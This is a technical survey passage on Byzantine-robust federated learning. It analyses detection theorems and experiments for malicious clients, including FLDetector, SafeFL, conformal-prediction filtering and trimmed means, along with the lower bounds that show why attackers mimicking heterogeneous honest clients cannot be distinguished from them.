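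A client that passes the tests does little harm, because its errors in $A_i$ and $B_i$ bound the damage it can do. Let $x^*$ be the best parameters. The client's total damage to the optimisation is the sum of $\langle g_{t,i} - \nabla f(x_t),\, x_t - x^*\rangle$ over the run. Splitting $x_t - x^*$ into $(x_t - x_1) + (x_1 - x^*)$ divides this sum into the error in $A_i$ and the inner product of the error in $B_i$ with a fixed vector of length at most $D$. Both errors are small for a client that passes the tests, so its total damage is at most $16DV\sqrt{TC}$, and the bound on its average damage per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

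Let a share $\alpha$ of the clients be Byzantine, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the parameters over the run. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the loss at $\bar{x}$ exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

$$\frac{LD^2}{T} + \frac{DV}{\sqrt{T}}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\Big),$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient of $f$ can change. Only the part with $\alpha$ is due to the attack. When high accuracy is required, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $1/m + \alpha^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 clients, ten Byzantine ones about double it and twenty multiply it by five.

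No algorithm can do much better. Suppose the benign gradients could come from either of two distributions with different optimal parameters. If the total variation distance between the two, taken over all rounds, is at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, attackers can choose their messages so that a randomly chosen client's messages have the same distribution in both cases. With 5% Byzantine clients, this limit is 0.053. Alistarh and colleagues use a known result of this kind to show that the part of their bound that depends on $\alpha$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

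The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every client the server excludes is Byzantine. It doesn't limit how many Byzantine clients the server misses, and Alistarh and colleagues state that some may remain at the end.

Even the one-sided claim needs a small correction, because the reference value for $B$ can come from a Byzantine client. Suppose there are ten clients and one parameter, scaled so that the threshold is 4. Six benign clients have sums of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and four Byzantine clients all have 4.1. Each Byzantine client has seven clients, including itself, within a distance of 4, so the server may choose it as the reference. The server then excludes the three benign clients with negative sums, because they are more than 4 away. Doubling the exclusion threshold for $B$ prevents this. Byzantine clients can then deviate further without being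 excluded, but only the constants in the final bound change.

### An exact identification theorem

One theorem under which the server finds every malicious client comes from conformal prediction, a method for reliably measuring the uncertainty of a model's answers. After training, each client tests the model on held-out cases and gives each case a score between 0 and 1, which is high if the model gave the correct answer a low probability. The server then finds the value that 90% of these scores are below. If the model diagnoses medical scans, for example, the system lists every diagnosis for a new scan that scores below this value, and the list contains the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time.

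A malicious client can report false scores. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, tested this on sleep recordings. False reports from 40% of the clients reduced the share of prediction lists that contained the right answer from about 90% to 83.5%. Filtering out suspicious clients brought the share back to 90.1%.

Each client sends a histogram of its scores, a vector with the share of scores in each of $H$ bins. For example, if there are four bins and a hospital's 100 held-out scans have 70, 20, 8 and 2 scores in them, the hospital sends (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02). An attacker that reports only zeros sends (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.37 away from the hospital's vector. One that reports only ones sends (0, 0, 0, 1), which is 1.22 away. The test uses these vectors instead of the model updates of the earlier sections, so it does not catch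 a client that poisoned the training but reports its scores honestly.

Let $K_b$ be the number of benign clients and $K_m$ the number of malicious ones. The server gives each client a maliciousness score, its average distance to its $K_b - 1$ nearest neighbours, and removes the $K_m$ clients with the highest scores. The main theorem of Kang and colleagues, like the previous one, bounds the damage an attack can do. A malicious client whose histogram is close enough to avoid removal can shift the 90% figure only by a limited amount. The identification result is a step of only a few lines in the proof of another theorem.

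Suppose all benign vectors lie within a radius $r$ of some centre, and every malicious vector is at least $d$ from that centre.

- By the triangle inequality, two benign vectors are at most $2r$ apart. A benign client has $K_b - 1$ benign neighbours to choose from, so its score is at most $2r$.
- A malicious client and a benign one are at least $d - r$ apart. A malicious client has at most $K_m - 1$ malicious neighbours, so at least $K_b - K_m$ of its nearest neighbours are benign. Its score is therefore at least $\frac{K_b-K_m}{K_b-1}(d-r)$, even if the attackers all send the same vector and are at distance zero from one another.

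Every malicious client has a higher score than every benign one if the second number exceeds the first, which means

$$r < \frac{K_b-K_m}{3K_b-K_m-2}\,d.$$

With eight benign clients and two malicious ones, the benign radius must be less than $0.3d$.

To see the condition hold and fail, suppose ten hospitals use histograms with two bins, for low and high scores. The share of high scores then determines each histogram, so we can use the difference between two shares as the distance. (The usual distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, which affects all the scores equally.) Seven benign hospitals are alike, an eighth benign hospital has unusually easy cases, and the other two are malicious. The centre is at 30%.

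| | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high scores at the seven similar hospitals | 40% | 50% |
| Share at the hospital with easy cases | 20% | 10% |
| Share reported by the two attackers | 80% | 80% |
| Benign radius $r$ (limit: 0.15) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Maliciousness score of the seven | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score of the hospital with easy cases | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Score of each attacker | 0.34 | 0.26 |
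| Hospitals removed | Both attackers | The hospital with easy cases and one attacker |

In the second case, the attackers are as far from the centre as before, but the benign hospitals have spread out. The one with easy cases is now further from the other benign hospitals than the attackers are.

### Whether the condition holds in practice

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) states exact identification as a separate theorem and connects it to training. In each round, a client exchanges only a random subset of the model's parameters, such as 15 out of 50. If attackers add random noise to their updates, sharing 30% of the parameters cuts the expected squared size of each attacker's noise to 30%. This can give the benign clients better models, although partial sharing also slows training, which works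 against the improvement. Better models bring the benign histograms closer together, which makes attackers easier to separate.

Their score adds up the distances to the $K_b - 1$ farthest neighbours where Kang and colleagues average over the nearest, but the proof is similar. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the benign centre and a centre for the malicious vectors, and let $r_b$ and $r_a$ be the radii around them. The server removes exactly the malicious clients if

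$$(K_b-1)(\Delta-r_a-r_b) > K_m(\Delta+r_a+r_b) + (K_b-1-K_m)\,2r_b.$$

The left side is the lowest score a malicious client can have, and the right side is the highest a benign client can have, with all $K_m$ attackers among its farthest neighbours. For the ten hospitals, the left and right sides are 2.8 and 2.2 in the first case and 2.1 and 3.4 in the second, so this version leads to the same conclusions.

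Lari and colleagues also bound the benign radius. If each client has at least $N$ held-out cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r_b \le \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2HK_b/\delta)}{N}} + (\text{a term for training error}).$$

In the main simulation, 80 benign and 20 malicious clients each use 100 bins and 1,000 cases. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the radius is at least 0.80, even if the trained models are perfect. But the condition requires a radius below 0.38 even when two histograms are 1.41 apart, the maximum possible distance. So the theorem as stated can't cover the simulation, which would need at least about 4,300 cases per client. The server still found all 20 malicious clients under each of three attacks, with no false accusations.

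The problem is the bound on the radius, not the method. The bound allows for the worst case in all 100 bins at once, which can't happen because the bins share the same 1,000 cases. The average squared distance between a histogram of $N$ independent scores and its expected value is at most $1/N$, so a typical distance here is about 0.03. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies when no single observation can change a result by much, implies that all 80 benign histograms lie within 0.12 of their centre with probability 95%.

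With that radius, the condition holds if all attackers send the same vector and $\Delta$ exceeds about 0.43. An attacker that reports only zeros is at least 0.5 away if no more than half of the benign scores fall into the lowest bin. So a theorem of this form covers the crudest attack at realistic sample sizes, provided that training error is negligible and the benign clients share one distribution of scores.

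The loose bound is also a poor guide to choosing the number of bins. It grows with $H$, which suggests using few bins. Lari and colleagues tried different numbers on a superconductor dataset, where the attackers added random noise to their scores. With 25 bins, the server missed an average of between five and six of the 20 attackers per run. With 200, it missed about one attacker in every 16 runs. The server always removed 20 clients, so for each attacker it missed, it removed a benign client instead.

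Attackers can also make their updates less conspicuous. Lari and colleagues report that the random attack becomes harder to counter as the added noise gets smaller. The theorem doesn't protect against this because it assumes the distance $\Delta$, which the attacker chooses.

### What the proofs need

| | Byzantine stochastic gradient descent | Filtering by histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Limited noise | Every benign gradient is within $V$ of the true one | Each benign client has enough independent held-out cases |
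| Similar benign data | All benign clients draw fresh examples from one distribution | Benign histograms differ only through chance and training error |
| Benign majority | Yes | Yes |
| Number of malicious clients | Not needed, but the server must know $V$ | Needed to decide how many clients to remove |
| Conspicuous attack | Not needed for the bound on the loss | Every malicious histogram must be far from the benign ones |

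Of the conditions in the table, similar data is the hardest for hospitals to meet, because lasting differences between their patients widen the benign radius and don't average out. Lari and colleagues assume in their theorem that all clients' data come from the same distribution, and they rely on experiments for clients whose data differ.

Knowing $V$ is also a strong requirement. The server excludes benign clients with noisy gradients if it sets $V$ too low, and lets attackers deviate further without being excluded if it sets $V$ too high. The theory of Alistarh and colleagues also requires a convex loss and one gradient per client per round, whereas clients in federated learning usually train neural networks and take several steps before sending an update.

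### Misjudging the number of malicious clients

A server that always removes a fixed number of clients will make mistakes whenever that number differs from the number of malicious clients, however good its scores are. If it removes 20 out of 100 clients and only ten are malicious, it removes at least ten of the 90 benign clients, a false positive rate of at least 11%. If 30 are malicious, it misses at least ten.

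The ranking itself depends less on $K_b$. Kang and colleagues show that the server can compute the scores with a rough guess, as long as it is larger than $K_m$ and no larger than the true $K_b$. For the ten hospitals, a guess of five lowers the limit on the benign radius only from $0.30d$ to $0.27d$.

The server still has to decide where to cut the ranking. For every possible cut, Kang and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the histograms below it. They choose the cut at which those histograms fit the distribution best compared with the ones above. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this gives exactly the right number of malicious clients, and the bound rises as the malicious histograms move further from the benign ones. The published bound is too high, because one of its error terms lacks a factor of $K_b$, the number of benign clients, that the proof requires. With 80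 benign clients, that term should be 80 times as large.

Lari and colleagues also tried a rule that does not require the number of attackers as an input. It flags clients whose distance from the median histogram is unusually large compared with the typical deviation. In the simulation with 100 clients, it flagged all 20 attackers and, on average, about one benign client.

The number of malicious clients also matters for training, because many robust aggregation rules have a setting for how many they should tolerate. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) work out what happens when a rule built for $\hat{f}$ Byzantine clients faces $f$ of them, out of $n$ clients in total.

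Underestimating the number of attackers can ruin the model. The trimmed mean, for example, drops the $\hat{f}$ highest and $\hat{f}$ lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose three benign clients send 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and two attackers each send −8.8. A server that expects one attacker drops one −8.8 and the 1.0, and the remaining values average about −2.4. The attackers could have sent any number, so the error has no limit. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that training can diverge in this situation even for well-behaved losses.

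Overestimating has a limited cost. Let $G^2$ be a bound on the average squared distance between the benign clients' gradients and their mean. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the benign loss stays at a level of order

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}}\,G^2$$

however long training runs, while it would be zero at an optimum. With 16 clients, four of them Byzantine, the fraction is 0.5 if the server assumes four and 1.4 if it assumes seven.

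This problem arises even if nobody attacks. If a rule tolerates 4 attackers among 16 clients, its output has to stay close to the average of any 12 similar updates. When 12 clients send identical updates, the rule must return that update and ignore the other 4, because they might be malicious. If those 4 are honest clients with different data, the model never learns from them.

Chen, Zhang and Huang tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, where the attackers sent random noise. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, and 10% is no better than guessing.

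| Assumed number of attackers | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When clients have similar data, a server should overestimate the number of attackers if the only goal is a good model. Assuming seven attackers when there are four lowers the model's performance by 1.8 percentage points, while assuming three lowers it by 50. Overestimating does much more harm when the goal is to identify malicious clients. A server that removes seven of the 16 clients when four are malicious accuses at least three of the 12 benign ones, a false positive rate of at least 25%.

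## Detection rules with partial guarantees

Some rules derive the cut-off from the clients' scores, so the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. Two of these rules have theorems, one bounding the probability of accusing a benign client and the other showing that benign clients score lower than malicious ones on average. Neither theorem limits how many attackers the server misses, so the case for both rules depends heavily on experiments.

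### Three standard deviations

Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, propose a two-stage rule. The server first compares the direction of each client's model with the directions of the last global model and the client's own previous model. If any similarity is too low, the second stage begins. The server measures the distance from each client's model to the last global model and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances. It then excludes every client whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$ from that round.

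The theorem concerns the second stage. If the distances follow a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the probability of removing a given benign client is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

For $\lambda = 3$ this bound is $e^{-4.5}/7.52$, or about 0.0015 per benign client per round. With 100 benign clients and 100 rounds, it still allows about 15 wrongful removals on average.

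The theorem gives no similar guarantee about missed attackers, because it assumes nothing about what they send. If a malicious update is no further from the global model than some benign updates, any distance threshold low enough to flag it also flags those benign updates.

The normality assumption is also doubtful. Han and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal. A squared distance is a sum over parameters, so the argument would work if a client's parameters varied independently. But they all depend on the same training data, and unusual data can shift many of them together. Han and colleagues add that the approximation is better with at least 30 clients. More clients make the average score across clients closer to normal, but they don't change the distribution of one client's score.

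Suppose 95 general hospitals are each at distance 1 from the global model and five honest specialist hospitals are each at distance 3. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the threshold for $\lambda = 3$ is 2.4. The server removes all five specialists, or 5% of the benign clients instead of 0.15%. Adding more hospitals in the same proportions would not change this percentage.

### Attackers in the average

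The server computes the mean and standard deviation from all clients, including any attackers. Suppose six benign clients are at distance 1 and four attackers at distance 5. The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation 2.1, which puts the three-sigma threshold at 8.8, well above the attackers' distance. If the attackers were at distance 50, the threshold would rise to about 97.

For any set of scores, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, implies that fewer than $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of the clients can score above the threshold.

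| $\lambda$ | Bound on removing a benign client | Share of clients the rule can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | Less than 80% |
| 1 | 24% | Less than 50% |
| 2 | 2.7% | Less than 20% |
| 3 | 0.15% | Less than 10% |

If a server removes clients whose scores are more than three standard deviations above the mean, it can remove at most nine of 100 clients per round. If 20 are malicious, it misses at least 11, however extreme their updates are. With ten clients it can never remove anyone, because no score among ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

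Han and colleagues use ten clients by default in their experiments, but their threshold is usually 0.5 rather than three. They tried values from 0.5 to 3 with 40% of the clients malicious, found that 0.5 worked best, and kept it for most later tests. At 0.5 the theorem guarantees very little, because it only bounds the probability of removing an honest client at 70%. Under a normal distribution the actual probability is 31%, so if nobody attacks and the second stage starts anyway, the server removes about three honest clients out of ten.

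The rule can still work well against crude attacks. When the attackers sent random weights, the server removed all 400 malicious submissions over 100 rounds and no benign ones. Such distant submissions raise the mean, which leaves benign clients safely below the threshold. False accusations are more likely when there is no attack or only a subtle one. The first stage is meant to prevent them by starting the second only when it detects signs of an attack. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first stage was right at least 93% of the time, but a single benign client with unusual data can trigger the second stage.

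Han and colleagues also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to let clients check that the server applied the rule correctly without revealing anyone's model. The proof can't show that the rule removed the right clients, so a specialist hospital that the server wrongly removed would still receive a valid proof.

### Predicting a client's next update

Distance from other clients is a poor test for malicious clients when honest clients differ from one another. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compares each client's updates with that client's past updates. The premise is that an honest client's updates all come from the same data and algorithm, so the server should be able to predict the next one. An attacker who fabricates updates may be less consistent.

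The prediction uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters change. In round $t$, the server predicts that client $i$ will send

$$\hat g_t^{(i)} = g_{t-1}^{(i)} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

This is the client's previous update plus the change expected from the movement of the global model. If each update is a gradient, the formula is exact when it uses the client's own Hessian, averaged along the path from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$. The server can't compute that Hessian without the client's data, so it uses one approximation, $\hat H_t$, for all clients, which it estimates from recent changes in the global model and in the combined update. It does this with L-BFGS, which avoids storing the full matrix. For a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries.

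Let $d_t^{(i)}$ be the distance between the predicted and the actual update. The server divides it by the total for all clients, so that every round counts equally, and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds:

$$s_t^{(i)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{d_{t-r}^{(i)}}{\sum_j d_{t-r}^{(j)}}.$$

If the clients' suspicion scores appear to form more than one group, the server splits them into two clusters and accuses the clients in the cluster with the higher average score.

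The theorem is that a benign client's expected score is lower than a malicious client's. It requires plain averaging, a small learning rate, and clients whose data all come from one distribution. The loss must also be smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most a constant times the change in the parameters. The theorem covers only one attack, in which each malicious client sends its true update with the sign reversed.

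A simple example shows why this attack stands out. Suppose the model has one parameter, all clients have the same data, and an honest gradient rises by 1 when the model moves. A reversed gradient then falls by 1. If 20% of the clients are malicious, the average gradient rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the server predicts a rise of 0.6 for every client. That prediction is off by 0.4 for each benign client and by 1.6 for each malicious one.

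If a share $m$ of the clients reverse their gradients, the error is $2m$ for benign clients and $2(1-m)$ for malicious ones, so benign clients have lower scores as long as they are the majority.

The theorem gives no error rates and no minimum difference between the expected scores. If the two groups' scores overlap almost completely, then by the total variation bound, no test on the scores can keep both error rates low.

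### Consistent clients with poisoned data

The theorem does not cover a client that poisons its data and then follows the algorithm. Its updates are gradients of a real loss, so they change from round to round in the same orderly way as an honest client's. The prediction of its updates is wrong only to the extent that its Hessian differs from the shared estimate, and the same error occurs for honest clients with unusual data.

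Suppose ten clients fit a line through the origin, as in the earlier linear regression example. The curvature of a client's loss, which is its Hessian in one dimension, depends on the size of its queries but not on the answers. Eight honest clients have a curvature of 1, and a ninth, also honest, has larger queries and a curvature of 3. The best parameter for all nine is 0. The tenth client poisons its data by making every answer ten times the query, so its best parameter is 10. Its queries are of ordinary size, so its curvature is 1. The average curvature is therefore 1.2, and if the global model moves by 0.5, the server predicts that every client's gradient will change by 0.6.

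| Client | Actual change in gradient | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary clients | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Honest client with larger queries | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Data poisoner | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The server would accuse the honest client and clear the poisoner, although the poisoner moves the final model from 0 to 0.83.

Jia and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that FLDetector "fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning attacks". Poisoned data can also change the curvature, and in one of their own tests FLDetector found 19 of 20 data poisoners. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect FLDetector to catch data poisoners.

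Newer methods still rely on smoothness and past updates. *SecureAFL* (2026) is designed for asynchronous training, in which clients send updates at different times. For each incoming update, the server measures how sharply the client's updates change as the model changes (the "Lipschitz factor") and ignores the update if it seems unreliable. The server also predicts missing clients' updates from their histories, but the paper acknowledges that a prediction based on a malicious client's history is itself malicious.

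### FLDetector in later tests

Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector on the same systems as FLForensics. The clients' data differed, which the theorem excludes.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy | Benign clients accused | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Scaling | 0.96 | 3 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, Scaling | 0.40 | 43 of 80 | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, Edge | 0.16 | 64 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
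| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ALIE | 0.00 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |

Accuracy here is the share of clients that the method classifies correctly. A rule that labels every client benign would score 0.80. Across the fifteen combinations of dataset and attack, FLDetector scored above 0.80 in only two and below 0.50 in twelve.

The accuracy of zero against ALIE means that the method separated benign and malicious clients perfectly but flagged the wrong group. The malicious clients must therefore have had the lower suspicion scores, which is the reverse of the order in the theorem. One possible reason is that ALIE bases its updates on averages over several clients, which vary less from round to round than one client's update does. A server could not fix the problem by flagging the group with lower scores, because the method would then fail against Scaling on MNIST.

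The low accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Scaling attack is more consistent with overlapping scores. Jia and colleagues attribute such failures to heterogeneity, which makes honest and malicious updates hard to distinguish.

FLDetector did much better in its original paper, which reports an accuracy of 1.00 on MNIST under ALIE, compared with 0.00 in the later test. Part of the gap for Scaling arises because the original tests multiplied malicious updates by 100, which made them easy to spot, while Jia and colleagues left them at their normal size. The attack can succeed without that multiplication. The difference under ALIE is harder to explain. Rivalry between research groups is an unlikely cause, since Neil Gong is an author of both papers.

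### Datasets and attacks that make detection look easy

FLDetector would have looked nearly perfect if it had been tested only on MNIST under the Scaling attack. Khan and colleagues found that around 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only MNIST, which they call intrinsically robust, and that 40% used simplistic attacks such as label flipping. Either choice may make a defence look stronger than it is.

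Theories like the one behind FLDetector suit FedSGD, in which each client returns a single gradient, better than FedAvg, in which each client takes several steps before reporting. In their benchmark *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues note that most model poisoning attacks and defences were developed for FedSGD. Khan and colleagues list the use of slowly converging algorithms such as FedSGD among their six pitfalls.

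*SoK* covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 settings. Ten of the defences assume iid data. Several of the attacks keep malicious updates within the normal spread of benign ones, and Zhang and colleagues observe that outlier detection can weaken when an attack makes only small changes. The benchmark measures the final model's accuracy and the attack's success, but not which clients the server identifies as malicious. A defence could do well on both measures while excluding honest clients in every round, as long as the remaining clients had enough data.

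### Methods that report good detection

The best recent results for detection during training come from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, SafeFL, generates its own test data.

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models into clusters and averages only the largest cluster.
2. It then creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until 15 training steps on them move the model in roughly the same way as 15 real rounds did.
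3. In every round after that, it measures the loss of each client's model on the artificial examples. In the stronger variant, SafeFL-CL, it clusters these losses and flags every client outside the largest cluster.

SafeFL has no theorem. It relies on a benign majority and on benign clients having similar losses on the artificial data. Dou and colleagues compared it with other methods on five datasets, four with the usual heterogeneity of 0.5 and one that was naturally heterogeneous. In these tests, 30% of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round. The table gives the range across the datasets. The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger among several malicious clients.

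| Method | Benign clients flagged when nobody attacks | Accuracy under Scaling | Accuracy under the distributed backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 35% to 44% | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| FLDetector | 32% to 48% | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| FLTrust | 11% to 25% | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| DeepSight | 0% to 8% | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% to 2% | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

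With 30% of the clients malicious, a server that classified every client as benign would have an accuracy of 0.70. An accuracy of 0.79 is only modestly better, but the results for SafeFL-CL are good. SafeFL-CL also had accuracies from 0.96 to 1.00 against the Trim attack, an untargeted attack by Fang and colleagues, and against a mixture of attacks.

FLDetector's reported accuracy depends heavily on the test set-up. Against the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.00, while Jia and colleagues report 0.40. Both tests used 100 clients, the same type of neural network and the same degree of heterogeneity. They differed in the share of malicious clients, which was 30% in one and 20% in the other, and possibly in the size of the malicious updates.

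The errors FLDetector makes when there is no attack matter more for real systems, where most clients are probably honest most of the time. A method that splits clients into clusters can mistake ordinary differences between honest clients for an attack. In these tests, FLDetector flagged at least roughly a third of the clients when none were malicious.

Some of the published numbers may be unreliable. The other variant, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median, so it should flag half the clients each round. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it would flag at least 20 benign clients, and its accuracy could not exceed 0.80. With no attackers, its accuracy would be 0.50. Dou and colleagues report between 0.90 and 0.94 for CIFAR-10 under these conditions, which doesn't fit their description of the rule. The false positive and false negative rates also match the accuracies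 only if the two columns are swapped. These problems don't directly affect SafeFL-CL, but they are a reason to want an independent test.

SafeFL also doesn't name malicious clients. When the server flags a client, it ignores that client's model for that round only. Dou and colleagues chose this because attackers may attack in only some rounds, and permanent removal could exclude benign clients. Their detection accuracies are averages over rounds, so they don't show how often the server would classify a client correctly over all of training.

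For example, SafeFL-CL flagged 2% of the clients on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, when nobody attacked. The system had 400 clients and trained for 2,000 rounds, so it flagged about eight benign clients per round. If the errors fell on clients at random, each client would be flagged about 40 times, and a server that accused every client it had ever flagged would accuse nearly all of them. A server could avoid this by accusing only clients with far more than 40 flags. But if the errors fell on the same eight clients every round, because their data were unusual, those eight would have as many flags as a client that attacked in every round.

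## Why a malicious client can look like a benign client with unusual data

A better detection rule can wrongly flag fewer benign clients when an attack makes malicious updates statistically different from benign ones. In some attacks, though, malicious clients send exactly the updates that benign clients with rare data would have sent, so there is no statistical difference to detect.

### Two worlds with the same reports

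Suppose ten clients each report one number, and the server wants the average of the benign clients' numbers. Eight clients report 0 and two report 1. If all ten are benign and the two hold rare data, the correct average is 0.2. If the two are malicious, it is 0.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer in both. An answer of 0.1 is off by 0.1 in each world, and any other answer is further off in one of them. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the errors in the two worlds add up to at least 0.2 whatever number the server draws.

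A rule that accuses the two clients with 90% probability when they are guilty also accuses them with 90% probability when they are innocent, because the total variation distance in the earlier bound is zero. The reports also don't change the odds that the clients are guilty. If honest clients with such data are ten times as common as attackers who imitate them, ten out of eleven accusations will be wrong.

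Knowing the number of malicious clients would rule out the first world, where there are none, but it wouldn't reveal which clients they are. Suppose the server knows that exactly two of the ten are malicious. They could be the two that report 1, or any two of the eight that report 0. In the second case, six benign clients hold 0 and two hold 1, so the correct average is 0.25. A server that removes the two clients reporting 1 would then remove two benign clients and keep both malicious ones. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, build their proofs on a pair of worlds like this, with equally many malicious clients in each.

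### A lower bound on the error

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turned the argument into a theorem about training. In the example, each client's number becomes a loss function of one parameter $x$. The eight ordinary clients have the loss $x^2/2$, lowest at 0, and the other two have $x^2/2 - x$, lowest at 1. The average loss of all ten clients is lowest at 0.2, while the average loss of the eight is lowest at 0.

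For the general case, let $\delta$ be the share of clients that are malicious. Let $f_i$ be the loss of benign client $i$ and $f$ the average loss of all benign clients. The heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ is a limit on how much the benign gradients differ:

$$\text{average over benign } i \text{ of } \|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The proof gives the ordinary clients the loss $\mu x^2/2$ and the unusual ones $\mu x^2/2 - \zeta x/\sqrt{\delta}$. The best parameter is then $\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta/\mu$ if the unusual clients are benign and 0 if they are malicious. Any algorithm misses by at least half that distance in one of the two worlds. Its loss there exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

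$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta}{2\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{8\mu},$$

and the squared gradient is at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$. (The published proof has a 4 in place of the 8, a slip that doesn't affect the order of the bound.) Setting $\delta = 0.2$, $\zeta^2 = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$ gives the example with ten clients.

The theorem therefore implies that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $\delta\zeta^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an algorithm that reaches this order, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant.

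Rare attackers can do less damage, but they are no easier to identify. Suppose one client in 1,000 reports 1 and the rest report 0. The correct average is 0.001 if that client is benign and 0 if it is malicious. The server can estimate 0.0005 and be off by only 0.0005 in either case, but it still can't tell which case is true.

More rounds do not help the server distinguish the two worlds either. Whatever $x$ the server sends, the eight ordinary clients return the gradient $x$ and the other two return $x - 1$. Malicious clients can calculate $x - 1$ from an invented loss just as benign clients calculate it from a real one, so the responses are the same in both worlds however many values of $x$ the server tries. Averaging over rounds removes independent noise, as in the earlier example with 25 rounds, but not lasting differences between clients' data. As Karimireddy and colleagues note, larger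 batches also fail, because they make a client's gradient more precise without making it more like the other clients' gradients.

### Copying a real client

Malicious clients can also all copy the same benign client, rather than invent a plausible one as in the example. Karimireddy and colleagues introduced this strategy as the mimic attack. The malicious clients watch the benign updates for about one pass through the data to find the direction in which these updates vary most, then copy the benign client whose updates lie furthest in that direction.

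Exact duplicates would reveal that someone is copying, since two clients rarely produce the same million numbers by chance. The server could then count the group as one client, which would undo the harm even if it couldn't tell who sent the original. But a copier can avoid detection this way by adding a little noise.

With plain averaging, the harm is limited because the attack only changes how much weight each benign update gets. The average moves by the malicious share of clients times the distance between the copied update and the benign average. Suppose four benign clients send 0, four send 1, and two malicious clients copy one of the 1s. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the median rises from 0.5 to 1 because six of the ten clients now send 1.

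### Robust rules without a typical client

The median is safer than the average when clients have similar data, but it can fail when their data differ, even if nobody attacks. If six honest clients send an update of 1 and five send −1, the average is 0.09 but the median is 1. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, also returns 1, as does the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. All three rules fail here because they are designed to find a typical client, and no client in this example is typical of the whole group.

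Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among clients, so most clients held only one or two digits. The first test had no attackers, but each digit was about half as common as the one before. In the second, all digits were equally common and five of the 25 clients were mimics. Training was much shorter in the second test, so even plain averaging scored lower. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without a remedy called bucketing.

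| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | 20% mimics | 20% mimics, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

Differences between the clients' data caused the low scores. When the clients' data were alike, every rule scored at least 97% in the first test and at least 90% in the second.

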